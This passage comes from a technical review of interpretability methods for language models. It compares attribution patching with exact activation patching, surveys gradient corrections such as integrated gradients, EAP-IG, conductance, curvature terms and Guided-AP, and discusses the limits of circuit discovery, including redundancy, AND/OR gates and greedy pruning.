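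Syed and colleagues then checked the estimates themselves on the third task, completing the documentation of Python functions. A straight line fitted to the estimated and measured effects of the edges explained only about a quarter of the variation ($R^2 = 0.27$). From its slope, 0.531, they concluded that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. For the worst outliers, the output changed quickly at the start of the patch and then levelled off, as in the logistic patch from 0 to 6.

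These results are compatible because selecting a circuit only requires the right edges to score above the rest. On the task with John and Mary, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. An estimate twice the true effect does no harm if the edge belongs in the circuit anyway. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the known circuits are an imperfect standard, since people found them by hand and may have made mistakes.

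Good circuit recovery is therefore weak evidence that individual scores are accurate. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* cites the method's strong results on an interpretability benchmark to confirm that it approximates interventions well. On the Python task, a method that recovered much of the circuit still estimated individual effects poorly.

### Where the error comes from

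Zhang and Wang divide the error into two parts:

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta+\Phi(\delta),\qquad |\Phi(\delta)|\le\frac{L\,\|\delta\|^3}{6}.$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation, so the first term, the curvature term, measures how the slope starts to change in the direction of the patch. The remainder $\Phi$ is cubic in the size of the patch, and the constant $L$ limits how quickly $H$ changes between the two activations. Halving a patch divides the curvature term by four and the limit on the remainder by eight, so the curvature term dominates when patches are small. But the logistic patch from 6 to −6 is large, and its curvature term is only −0.18, while the remainder is −0.79.

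The curvature in this formula is that of the whole path from the component to the output. Zhang and Wang compared it with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, the nonlinear step that turns its input into its output. Across three model families, the path's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. They conclude that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and that nobody can predict it by inspecting the patched component alone.

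However, Kramár and colleagues also found that in Pythia-410M the median error was 35% for patches just before a neuron's activation function and 4% for patches just after it. They note that the intervention has the same effect at either point, because the new input to the function produces the new output. The extra error must therefore come mostly from the activation function, although the two samples of neurons were not identical. Curvature at the starting point can fail to predict this error because a patch may move the neuron far from that point, and because the output depends much more on some neurons than on others.

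The bank network shows how this happens. For a homeowner in debt without a steady job, the input to neuron J's activation function is −1, so J outputs 0. Patching in the value 1 from an applicant with a steady job and little debt raises the network's sum from 1 to 2. The activation function is flat at −1, so the estimated effect of patching its input is 0. Patching its output instead gives an estimate of 1, which is exact.

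### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang measured the errors of uncorrected estimates for 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the absolute errors for the five components with the largest true effects, then divided by the range of true effects. If the true effects run from −0.2 to 0.8, an error of 50% means the estimates for the top five are off by 0.5 on average.

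| Task | Models | Error on the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient (John and Mary) | 5 | 15–22% |
| Completing a year with a later one | 4 | 7–44% |
| Recalling a fact | 5 | 42–69% |

The errors don't clearly shrink in larger models. On factual recall they were 53% for Llama-3.1-8B and 61% for Gemma-2-9B. The patches may partly explain why the errors differ between tasks. The first task swapped one name for another, while the other two replaced a token with a random one, which could change the activations less naturally.

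Such errors can leave an important attention head out of a circuit. In GPT-2 Small, head L4H11 (layer 4, head 11) detects repeated words, which helps the model identify John as the repeated name. Its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.174, which ranked 27th. L4H11 was the only one of the 20 most important heads that attribution patching missed.

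Averaging over more texts makes the estimates more stable but does not necessarily bring them closer to the true average effect, because the errors are not purely random. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to have the same direction on different texts for the same task. In their GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

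### What a score near zero means

Attribution patching is inexact, unlike activation patching, and its error has no known bound. A score near zero means only that the output barely changes when the activation starts to move towards its new value. This can happen because no later part of the network uses the component, or because the component controls the output but is saturated.

A bound on curvature would distinguish the two. If the activation is a single number and the second derivative of $M$ is at most $C$ in absolute value along the path, the error is at most $C\delta^2/2$. For the logistic function, $C$ is about 0.096. A patch from 6 to 5.5 then has a score of −0.001 and an error of at most 0.012, so its effect is small. For the patch from 6 to −6, the error bound is 6.9, which is useless because the output is always between 0 and 1.

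For large networks, nobody has a bound of this kind that is both reliable and tight. Zhang and Wang estimated the constant $L$ from the curvature at three points along each patch. Their bound on the remainder held for 82% of the tested cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The true constant would give a bound that always holds, so their estimates were too low in the other cases. Without a valid bound, a low score is no evidence that a component has no effect.

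### When the estimate is good

The estimate works best when the patch is small and the output responds to it almost linearly. For example, Nanda expects good results when an attention weight moves from 0.3 to 0.7, and bad ones when it moves from near zero to near one. The last row of the logistic table nearly matches the move from 0.3 to 0.7, and its estimate is only 11% too low. Nanda also expects better results near the end of a network, where fewer layers remain to make the response nonlinear, but the evidence for this is mixed. Zhang and Wang's estimates of $L$ fell steadily from the first layer to the last in GPT-2, but not in Gemma-2-2B.

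The accuracy of the estimates depends heavily on the type of component. In Zhang and Wang's measurements, the median error was 4% to 7% for attention heads' outputs and for neurons patched after their activation function. The error rose to 33% to 46% for neurons patched before that function, for the residual stream and for the outputs of whole layers. Estimates were most accurate for features from sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activations into thousands of directions, few of which are active at once. In GPT-2, the correlation between these features' estimated and measured effects was above 0.999.

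The approximation error also depends on the output score. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) write in *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching* that most effects are linear and additive in the logits, while log-probabilities can saturate. In one test by Zhang and Wang, on neurons patched before their activation function, the error was 33% for a single logit, 39% for a logit difference and 41% for a log-probability, so choosing the best score reduced the error but left most of it.

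Estimates can also be useful for ranking components even when the estimated sizes are wrong. Zhang and Wang compared the rankings of attention heads by estimated and true effect using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, which means the two rankings order a random pair of heads the same way about 68% to 86% of the time. Zhang and Wang call this agreement strong, which seems overstated for the low end. The highest value came from factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, where the error on the top five heads was 52%.

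Kramár and colleagues recommend attribution patching mainly for neurons and attention heads, and ordinary activation patching for whole layers. This advice makes sense given the computation required as well as the errors. A model may have billions of neuron activations, too many to patch one at a time, but it has only a few dozen layers, so a researcher can usually patch each layer directly.

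## Correcting gradient estimates, and what each correction restores

Attribution patching goes wrong because it treats the slope at the start of a patch as constant. A correction needs more information, either about the slope further along the patch or about the exact effects of some components. Getting that information has to take little compute, because activation patching measures one component's effect exactly in a single forward pass.

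### Averaging the gradient along the patch

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017 for scoring input features, uses the average slope along the straight line from the old value to the new one. For a single component, with everything else held fixed, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\delta\cdot\int_0^1\nabla M(a+t\delta)\,dt.$$

The right-hand side is therefore the exact patching effect, and the only error comes from replacing the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. The logistic patch from 6 to −6 has a true effect of −0.995 and a gradient estimate of −0.030. If we divide the path into six pieces of length 2, the slopes at the midpoints 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and −5 are 0.007, 0.045, 0.197, 0.197, 0.045 and 0.007. Multiplying each slope by −2 and adding the results gives −0.994.

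The average also handles the flat part of an activation function. When a patch moves the input of the bank network's neuron J from −1 to 1, the slope is 0 over the first half of the range and 1 over the second. The average slope is ½ and the input changes by 2, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1, which is the true effect.

However, the method requires too much computation to be useful for single components. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so with ten points per head Zhang and Wang count 10,240 backward passes for each prompt, compared with 1,024 forward passes to patch every head exactly.

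### Moving all components together

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, make the averaging affordable by moving the whole network at once. Their method is called EAP-IG, for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It blends the embeddings of the two texts, meaning the vectors that represent their tokens, and runs the network on each blend. If $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the original and the other text, the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

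$$(a'_u-a_u)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{\text{input of }v}\,M\!\left(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\right).$$

All edges share the same passes, so the method takes about $m$ times as much compute as attribution patching. Hanna and colleagues found $m=5$ sufficient. Blending also makes KL divergence usable as the output score, because its gradient is not zero on a blend.

EAP-IG's scores no longer estimate the effect of patching one component alone. Suppose the output is the product of two activations, both 1 on the original text and 0 on the other text. Patching either one alone lowers the output from 1 to 0, and the ordinary gradient estimates this effect exactly. EAP-IG lowers both activations together, so with many steps the average slope is 0.5 and each activation scores −0.5. Each score is half the effect of patching that activation alone, though the two scores add up to the effect of patching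 both.

Hanna and colleagues used EAP-IG and attribution patching to score the edges of GPT-2 Small on six tasks. EAP-IG's estimates correlated better with the true effects, with coefficients above 0.8 on every task. But EAP-IG ranked the full set of edges less accurately than attribution patching did, and its ranking was more accurate only among roughly the top 50.

Those top edges matter most for building a circuit, and EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as attribution patching's on every task. The difference was large on subject–verb agreement, where attribution patching gave a low score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first feed-forward layer, and its circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges. But on the task with John and Mary, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits built from exact patching scores quickly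 passed 80%. EAP-IG is a better way to choose edges, but its scores are no more reliable as estimates of each edge's effect.

### Weighting each gradient by the actual movement

EAP-IG moves the input in equal steps, but an activation deep in the network may barely move in one step and jump in the next. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, take account of this with an older quantity called conductance. Divide the path between the two inputs into $K$ steps. Let $a_k$ be the activation after $k$ steps and $g_k$ the gradient of $M$ with respect to it at that point. The two scores are then

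$$I_{\mathrm{IG}}=\frac{a_K-a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k,\qquad I_{\mathrm{Cond}}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k).$$

Integrated gradients gives every gradient the same weight. Conductance multiplies each gradient by the distance that the activation actually moves while that gradient applies.

Wu and colleagues study functions that add up separate branches, each depending on its own activation. They prove that if patching one branch changes the output more than patching another, conductance always gives the first branch the larger score in absolute value. Integrated gradients can reverse the order. Conductance preserves it because, within a branch, slope times movement adds up to the change in the branch's output as the steps get smaller, so the score equals the patching effect.

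Their counterexample for integrated gradients moves an input from 0 to 3. The first branch's activation rises from 0 to 5/3, but unevenly:

| Input | Movement of the activation | Slope | Share of conductance | Share of integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| Total | 5/3 | – | 2/3 | 10/9 |

The activation does most of its moving where the output ignores it. Patching this branch changes the output by 2/3, as conductance correctly gives, but integrated gradients gives 10/9. The second branch has an effect of 1 and scores 1 under both methods, so integrated gradients ranks the branches the wrong way round. (The paper prints the two integrated-gradients scores as 10/3 and 3. Both are three times too large, but their order is right.)

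The theorem does not fully cover real networks, because the residual stream is a sum of branches but later layers process that sum nonlinearly. In the example with the product of two activations, conductance also gives each of them −0.5. Wu and colleagues argue that sums are still informative because any smooth function can be approximated by a sum to first order. This holds for small changes, but patches are often large.

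In their experiments, conductance was not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG, although its circuits changed by the same amount or less when they drew a new sample of prompts. They suggest that the advantage disappears because patching everything outside a circuit moves the activations off the path used to compute the scores. They used 200 steps for both methods on these models, 40 times as many as Hanna and colleagues used.

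### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang stay at the starting point and add the curvature term that attribution patching leaves out:

$$\hat\Delta_{\mathrm{HVP}}=\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta.$$

A program can compute $\delta^\top H\delta$ without storing the matrix $H$, which can be very large. It differentiates the number $\nabla M\cdot\delta$ to get the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$, then takes the dot product with $\delta$. This correction takes one extra backward pass and leaves only the cubic remainder as error.

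For a large patch, that remainder can be most of the error. On the logistic patch from 6 to −6, the corrected estimate is −0.206, still a fifth of the true effect, because the function's curvature at 6 is almost as small as its slope.

The multi-step version cuts the patch into $K$ equal pieces and computes a new gradient and curvature term at the start of each. The bound on each piece's remainder shrinks by a factor of $K^3$, and there are $K$ pieces, so the bound on the total error is $L\|\delta\|^3/(6K^2)$. Five pieces bring the logistic estimate to −0.991. But the actual error may not closely follow the $1/K^2$ pattern. Two pieces give −1.56, because the second piece starts at 0, where the slope is steepest.

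Zhang and Wang's results show both the benefit and the danger. The table gives the same top-five error as before, in percent:

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
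| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

In GPT-2, a one-step correction moves the underestimated head L4H11 from 27th place to 12th. In Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that the same correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. A user who applied it without exact measurements would have no direct sign that the error had grown.

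Factual recall hardly improves. This is puzzling, because integrated gradients for a single head should converge to the exact effect as the number of points grows. But in Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. So nonlinearity along the patch probably doesn't account for all of the remaining error. One possible cause is a mismatch between the intervention that the integral follows and the one used to compute the true values.

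The gain also depends on the type of component. One step cut the median error by 72% to 90% for attention heads and by 56% to 67% for neurons patched before their activation function. For neurons patched after it, one step cut the error by only 2% to 7%, but those estimates were already good.

Computation time is a more serious objection. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang and colleagues found that one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches. On the John and Mary task in Gemma-2-9B, a four-step correction of 256 neurons took 132 seconds per layer. Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 125 seconds and had no approximation error.

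The correction can save time only if many components share the same passes, and Zhang and Wang describe a version that handles all components together. But a shared Hessian-vector product mixes each component's own curvature and its interactions with all the others, and the estimate of its separate effect should include only its own curvature. In Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the combined size of a head's interactions was typically 77 times its own curvature. They had to average over random sign patterns to separate the two, and the result was still noisy.

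### A warning score, and why the bound is not a certificate

The curvature term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define the reliability score as its size relative to the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. The recommended threshold is 0.3. The logistic patch from 6 to −6 scores about 6, so the score correctly flags that estimate as unreliable, even though the correction fails there. L4H11 scores 1.32, which is also above the threshold.

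In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 40% of components. It caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, and 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. Out of 1,000 components, it would flag 400, of which 144 would have bad estimates, and miss about 18 bad estimates among the other 600. An unflagged component therefore has about a 3% chance of an error this large, compared with 16% for components in general.

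That filter is useful, but the numbers may not hold elsewhere. In another of their experiments with the same model, the same threshold flagged only 7% of components, and correcting those reduced the median error by 10%.

The score can also miss a large error. For the logistic patch from 0 to 6, the curvature at the start is exactly zero, so $\tilde R$ is zero even though the estimate of 1.5 is three times the true effect. The curvature correction is also zero, so it leaves the estimate unchanged.

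If we knew the constant $L$, we could close this gap by adding the limit on the remainder to the corrected estimate, and be certain of the result. But Zhang and Wang estimate $L$ from only three points, the start, middle and end of the patch, so their estimate misses any faster change in curvature between those points.

The estimated error limit can be far too low. In the logistic patch, the curvature is close to zero at all three points (6, 0 and −6), so the estimated constant is only 0.0004. The resulting limit on the error after one correction is 0.12, but the actual error is 0.79. In GPT-2, the 18% of cases in which the estimated limit failed were mostly in the first layer.

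A valid constant does not help much here. For the logistic function it is 1/8, which guarantees only that the error is at most 36 after one step and 1.44 after five, even though the output always lies between 0 and 1. For large patches, a bound that always holds is usually too loose to be informative.

### Measuring a few components exactly

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues propose, adjusts gradient estimates without using curvature. It measures a few components exactly and uses the errors in the gradient estimates for those components to adjust the estimates for the rest.

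On a single prompt, the method measures 256 neurons in a layer exactly. It first sorts the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates and measures eight from each group, 64 in all. It then adds the median error of this pilot sample to the estimate of every neuron it does not measure. Finally, it measures the 192 neurons with the largest remaining estimates and replaces those estimates with the exact values.

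Shifting the estimates by the median error helps when most errors have the same sign. Suppose five unmeasured neurons have errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and −0.01, whose absolute values add up to 0.09. Shifting all five estimates by the median, 0.02, reduces that total to 0.05. If the errors were −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the median would be zero and the shift would change nothing.

The alternative is to use every measurement to check the largest estimates. Zhang and colleagues show that, for the same number of measurements, the advantage of shifting the estimates over this alternative equals the benefit of the best possible shift, minus the loss from estimating that shift, minus the error that the pilot measurements would have removed if they had been used to check large estimates. Shifting is therefore better only when the errors lean clearly to one side and cluster around their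 median.

These conditions held in Gemma-2-9B. Compared with checking the largest estimates for the same running time, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% on the John and Mary task, 20% on subject–verb agreement and 26% on factual completion. The pilot has to be representative. Taking the shift from the largest estimates instead gave a higher error than using no shift in eight of nine settings.

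These percentages describe a reduction in an error that was already small. In a comparison on the John and Mary task, the errors of ordinary attribution patching added up to 1.5% of the total of all true effects, compared with 0.95% for Guided-AP. Both Guided-AP and simple checking found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The improvement is in the many small effects, which matters for adding them up but hardly at all for finding the top components. The shift can also make individual scores worse. Attribution patching correctly gives an effect of exactly zero for a neuron with the same activation on both texts, but the shift moves that estimate away from zero.

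Guided-AP can also correct estimates of average effects over many prompts. A component's error tends to recur on prompts for the same task, so the method measures the exact effects of some components on 50 groups of calibration prompts, then adds each component's average error to its average estimate on new prompts. On factual completion, this cut the error of the averages by 75% in one model and 79% in another, with no exact measurements on the new prompts. Using the measured effects themselves as the averages gave 6 to 15 times as much error, so the calibration data are much more useful for correcting the estimates than for replacing them.

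A correction of this kind improves an average only if it has the same sign as the average error and is less than twice as large. If the estimate is too low by 0.04, adding 0.07 still helps, but adding 0.09 makes it worse. On the John and Mary task in Qwen2.5-7B, the corrections did not meet these conditions often enough, and they raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to selection, because they calibrated mostly where the estimates were large, and errors there may not be typical. On subject–verb agreement they could not establish any gain. Where the correction did help, it saved more time than its calibration took only after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. For fewer prompts, exact patching is a better use of the time.

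### Repairing the backward pass

Three other methods change how the gradient flows back through the network, each aimed at a known fault.

AtP*, from Kramár and colleagues, corrects errors caused by saturation in attention and by cancellation between paths. For a patched query or key, it computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. To address cancellation, it repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, so that a direct and an indirect effect cannot cancel in every pass.

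GIM corrects a different problem with softmax. When one token's attention score falls, weight moves to other tokens. If they carry similar information, the output barely changes, so the gradient understates how much the first token matters. GIM removes the term that causes this from the backward pass, and also adjusts the gradient through normalisation. RelP replaces gradients with coefficients that pass credit for the output back from layer to layer.

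Zhang and Wang compared AtP* and GIM with their own correction on Pythia-410M. For attention heads, the error was 4.4% without correction, 2.9% with AtP*, 2.6% with GIM and 1.0% with one curvature step. For neurons patched before their activation function, the error was 35% without correction, and neither AtP* nor GIM brought it below 31%, which makes sense because both mainly correct attention. Zhang and Wang had to rebuild AtP* from its published description, so its figures are only a rough guide.

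GIM did much worse on the five heads with the largest effects, where its error was higher than that of uncorrected attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. In GPT-2 on the John and Mary task, GIM raised the error from 18% to 55%. GIM is meant to find edges that make a faithful circuit, and Zhang and Wang accept that it may still be good at that. As with EAP-IG, a score that helps to select a circuit can be a poor estimate of any one component's effect.

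### What complete and linear attributions cannot show

Integrated gradients restores something that the plain gradient lacks: when features or components move together, their scores add up to the total change in the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this property comes at a price. Their theorems are about input features, and apply to every method with two properties:

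- The method is complete if the scores add up to the model's output on the input minus its average output on a baseline, such as a black image or the training data.
- It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the others.

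Suppose a bank's model gives an approval probability of 0.8 to an applicant with a credit score of 700, and 0.5 at the baseline score of 500. If credit score is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to be 0.3. The attribution is the same whether the probability rises or falls just above 700, so the applicant cannot tell from it whether a slightly higher score would help.

The main theorem generalises this example. Take any two ways in which the output might respond to one feature near the input, such as rising and falling. Consider a user who sees only the attributions and has to decide which of the two is true. Let $p$ be the user's lowest probability of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and $q$ the same for the second. Then

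$$p+q\le 1.$$

Flipping a coin achieves $p+q=1$, so in the worst case the user does no better than guessing. The theorem assumes that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood, and that the class of models includes certain piecewise linear functions, which neural networks can represent. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model in the class has that behaviour and receives that number as its attribution.

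The plain gradient does not have this weakness. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. In the logistic example, the slope at 6 is 0.0025, which is right for a small change but badly wrong for a patch to −6. Integrated gradients gives −0.995, which is right for the patch but does not measure the effect of small changes.

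Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the theorem's conclusion is not limited to the worst case, or to arbitrary functions that training would not produce. For a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, a complete and linear attribution disagrees in sign with the slope 25% to 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions revealed which direction to move a feature, or whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

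Another reply is that attributions were meant only to compare an input with its baseline, not to answer questions about small changes. The theorem does not rule out that use. When a single component moves by itself, integrated gradients measures the effect of the full patch exactly. The problem arises when a user takes a score near zero to mean that the model ignores a feature. In a clinical-trial study that Bilodeau and colleagues cite, researchers concluded from such scores that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results.

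Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding which change matters, then running the model on inputs changed in that way. For a component inside a network, this means activation patching with the values of interest.

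## From scores of single components to a circuit

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual search for a circuit as having two stages. A program first scores every component or edge, then selects some of them, typically those with the highest scores. This selection assumes that components that each have a small effect also have a small effect together, which can be false even if every score is exact.

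In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested edge scores on a model they had trained to contain a known circuit for the task with John and Mary. They measured how well the scores separate the circuit's edges from all others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random scores get about 0.5. The result was 0.73 for attribution patching and 0.28, worse than chance, for exact activation patching of every edge. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that exact patching measures each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when several edges change together.

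### Redundancy and conjunction

Suppose a network's output is $a+b-ab$, where the activations $a$ and $b$ are both 1 on the original input and both 0 on another. This is an OR gate, since the output is 1 if either activation is 1. Patching either one alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, so each has a score of zero. Patching both lowers the output to 0. A program that drops components with zero scores would drop both, and the remaining circuit would give the wrong output.

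Better estimates of the single effects don't help, because those effects really are zero. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $1-b=0$, and the second derivative with respect to $a$ alone is also zero, so a second-order correction adds nothing. For a joint patch, the second-order expansion contains an extra sum over pairs:

$$\Delta_{\text{joint}}\approx\sum_i g_i\delta_i+\tfrac12\sum_i H_{ii}\delta_i^2+\sum_{i<j}H_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j.$$

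Here $g_i$ is the gradient for component $i$, $\delta_i$ is the change in its activation, and $H_{ij}$ is a second derivative. For the OR gate, $H_{ab}=-1$ and both changes are −1, so the cross term is −1 and accounts for the whole effect.

An AND gate has the opposite problem. If the output is $ab$, each single patch has an effect of −1, and so does the joint patch. The two single-patch scores add up to −2, twice the true effect, and the cross term of +1 corrects the total. EAP-IG, which moves all activations together, gives each activation a score of −0.5 for both gates. It therefore detects the redundant pair, but its scores don't distinguish redundancy from conjunction.

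Zhang and Wang note that the number of Hessian-vector products needed to measure all cross terms grows with the square of the number of components. The 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs. Even measuring every pair may not be enough. If three components each suffice for the output, patching any two of them changes nothing, so every pairwise cross term is zero. Finding small circuits is hard in general partly because such combinations can be any size.

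### Backup heads

GPT-2 has redundancy of a slightly different kind. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) worked out its circuit for the John and Mary task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They found "name mover" heads that help produce the right name, and backup heads that become active when the name movers are deleted. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of 0.14 for the main name movers and 0.74 for the backups, so a ranking by exact scores puts the backups first.

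This can be corrected by holding some later components at their original values during a patch, so that they cannot compensate. The score, averaged over many choices of which components to patch and which to hold, is then 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups. Holding components fixed works here because the backups are inactive at first. It would not help with $a+b-ab$ if $b$ is already 1 when $a$ changes, since only patching both reveals the effect there.

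Scoring many sets exactly is too slow for large models, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues train a ranking instead. Their method, JuntaLearner, repeatedly draws a set of heads, patches the whole set, and makes heads more likely to be drawn again if they increase the effect. The sets start large and shrink during training.

Across 15 combinations of model and task, with one configuration per model, JuntaLearner was only slightly better than exact single-head scores. On a scale that rewards small circuits, it got 0.65 for how much patching the circuit damaged task performance, against 0.64 for the exact scores, and both got 0.59 for faithfulness. Ranking the exact scores by absolute value lowered their damage result from 0.64 to 0.56, so the treatment of signs mattered more on these tasks than the use of sets. Interactions did have some effect, because JuntaLearner worked better when it started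 with large sets than when it trained only on single heads. JuntaLearner was also faster, taking about 15 minutes on Llama-3.1-8B's slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for the exact scores.

### Telling AND from OR

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, detect AND and OR gates by patching in both directions. "Noising" inserts activations from the altered text into a run on the original text, and "denoising" does the reverse. For two activations that are 1 on the original text and 0 on the altered one, the effects of patching just one are:

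| Output | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| AND: $ab$ | −1 | 0 |
| OR: $a+b-ab$ | 0 | +1 |
| Sum: $a+b$ | −1 | +1 |

Chen and colleagues therefore find one circuit by noising and another by denoising. They assign edges found only by noising to AND gates, edges found only by denoising to OR gates, and edges found by both to sums.

Faithfulness and completeness require different edges at AND and OR gates. A faithful circuit needs every input of an AND gate but only one input of an OR gate. Chen and colleagues call a circuit complete if deleting it from the model destroys the behaviour, which requires every input of an OR gate but only one of an AND gate. Most search methods use noising alone, so they tend to find faithful circuits that leave out redundant parts.

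Chen and colleagues tested the idea on three tasks in GPT-2 Small with three search methods: ACDC, attribution patching, and Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep by gradient descent. The gates behaved roughly as expected. Deleting two edges of an AND gate changed the output about as much as deleting one, while deleting one edge of an OR gate changed it little. Deleting circuits found with both directions lowered the model's performance more than deleting noising circuits with the same number of edges, though the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful.

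The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For circuits of 5,000 edges on the John and Mary task, the average number of edges that differed between two runs fell by 127 for ACDC and by about 510 for Edge Pruning. This makes sense because a search that needs only one input of an OR gate may pick a different one each time.

The classification depends on how many edges each direction keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some edges of sums appear only in the noising circuit and look like edges of AND gates. Chen and colleagues keep the two circuits about equally large to limit this. They also acknowledge that the method does not capture XOR gates, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Patching one input of an XOR gate changes the output by 1 in either direction, so the gate looks like a sum if only the size of the change is considered,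 even though patching both inputs leaves the output unchanged.

### What greedy pruning guarantees

Greedy pruning avoids adding up scores by deleting components one at a time, as long as the rest of the network still passes a faithfulness test. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this procedure with a cheaper and a more thorough version. All three return a circuit that passes the test, but they differ in what they guarantee about superfluous parts:

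| Procedure | Tests for 1,024 components | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about 10 | Quasi-minimal: at least one component is necessary |
| One pass | 1,024 | Reaches a quasi-minimal circuit along the way |
| Passes until nothing changes | up to 524,800 | Locally minimal: no single component can go |

Hadad and colleagues use a network of six nodes and two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, to show how weak local minimality can be. Node 1 copies $x_2$. Nodes 2 and 3 both copy $x_1$, nodes 4 and 5 are both 1 when the inputs differ, and node 6 is always 0. The output is the XOR of all six nodes, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Nodes 2 and 3 cancel, as do nodes 4 and 5, so the output always equals $x_2$. A circuit passes the test if it still outputs $x_2$ on all four inputs when the nodes outside it are set to 0.

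The circuit {1, 2, 3} passes, but it fails if any single node is removed. Removing node 1 makes the output always 0, and removing node 2 or node 3 makes it 1 when the inputs differ. Yet node 1 passes by itself, so the other two nodes are unnecessary. The circuit {2, 4} also passes and is subset-minimal, although it is twice as large as necessary.

Greedy pruning does not even reach the three-node circuit. Whatever order it uses, it can delete only node 6 from the full network, because deleting any other node changes the output. This leaves five nodes, although one would be enough, and further passes remove no more.

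The excess can be arbitrarily large in networks of ordinary neurons. Hadad and colleagues construct a network whose output is $x$ plus any number of pairs of identical neurons with opposite signs, which cancel. Deleting only one neuron of a pair changes the output, so pruning keeps them all. With 100 pairs, pruning returns 201 hidden neurons when one is enough.

### When pruning reaches a subset-minimal circuit

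If the test is monotone, one pass of greedy pruning returns a subset-minimal circuit, as it does for sufficient reasons. Hadad and colleagues give conditions that make a circuit test monotone. The test must require the circuit to match the full network, within a tolerance, on every input in a domain $Z$ and for all activations that inputs in a second domain $Z'$ can produce in the components outside the circuit. $Z'$ must contain $Z$, and the activations must be "closed under concatenation", meaning that if one input in $Z'$ produces certain values in some components and another produces certain values in others, then some input in $Z'$ produces all of those values together.

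Under this condition, adding a component to a circuit replaces a range of possible values with the single value that the component computes. That value was already in the range, so the larger circuit is tested only on cases that the smaller one has passed.

Closure is very demanding. In the XOR network, nodes 2 and 3 are always equal, so no input makes one 0 and the other 1. In a network with several layers, the early activations determine the later ones, which rules out most combinations of activations.

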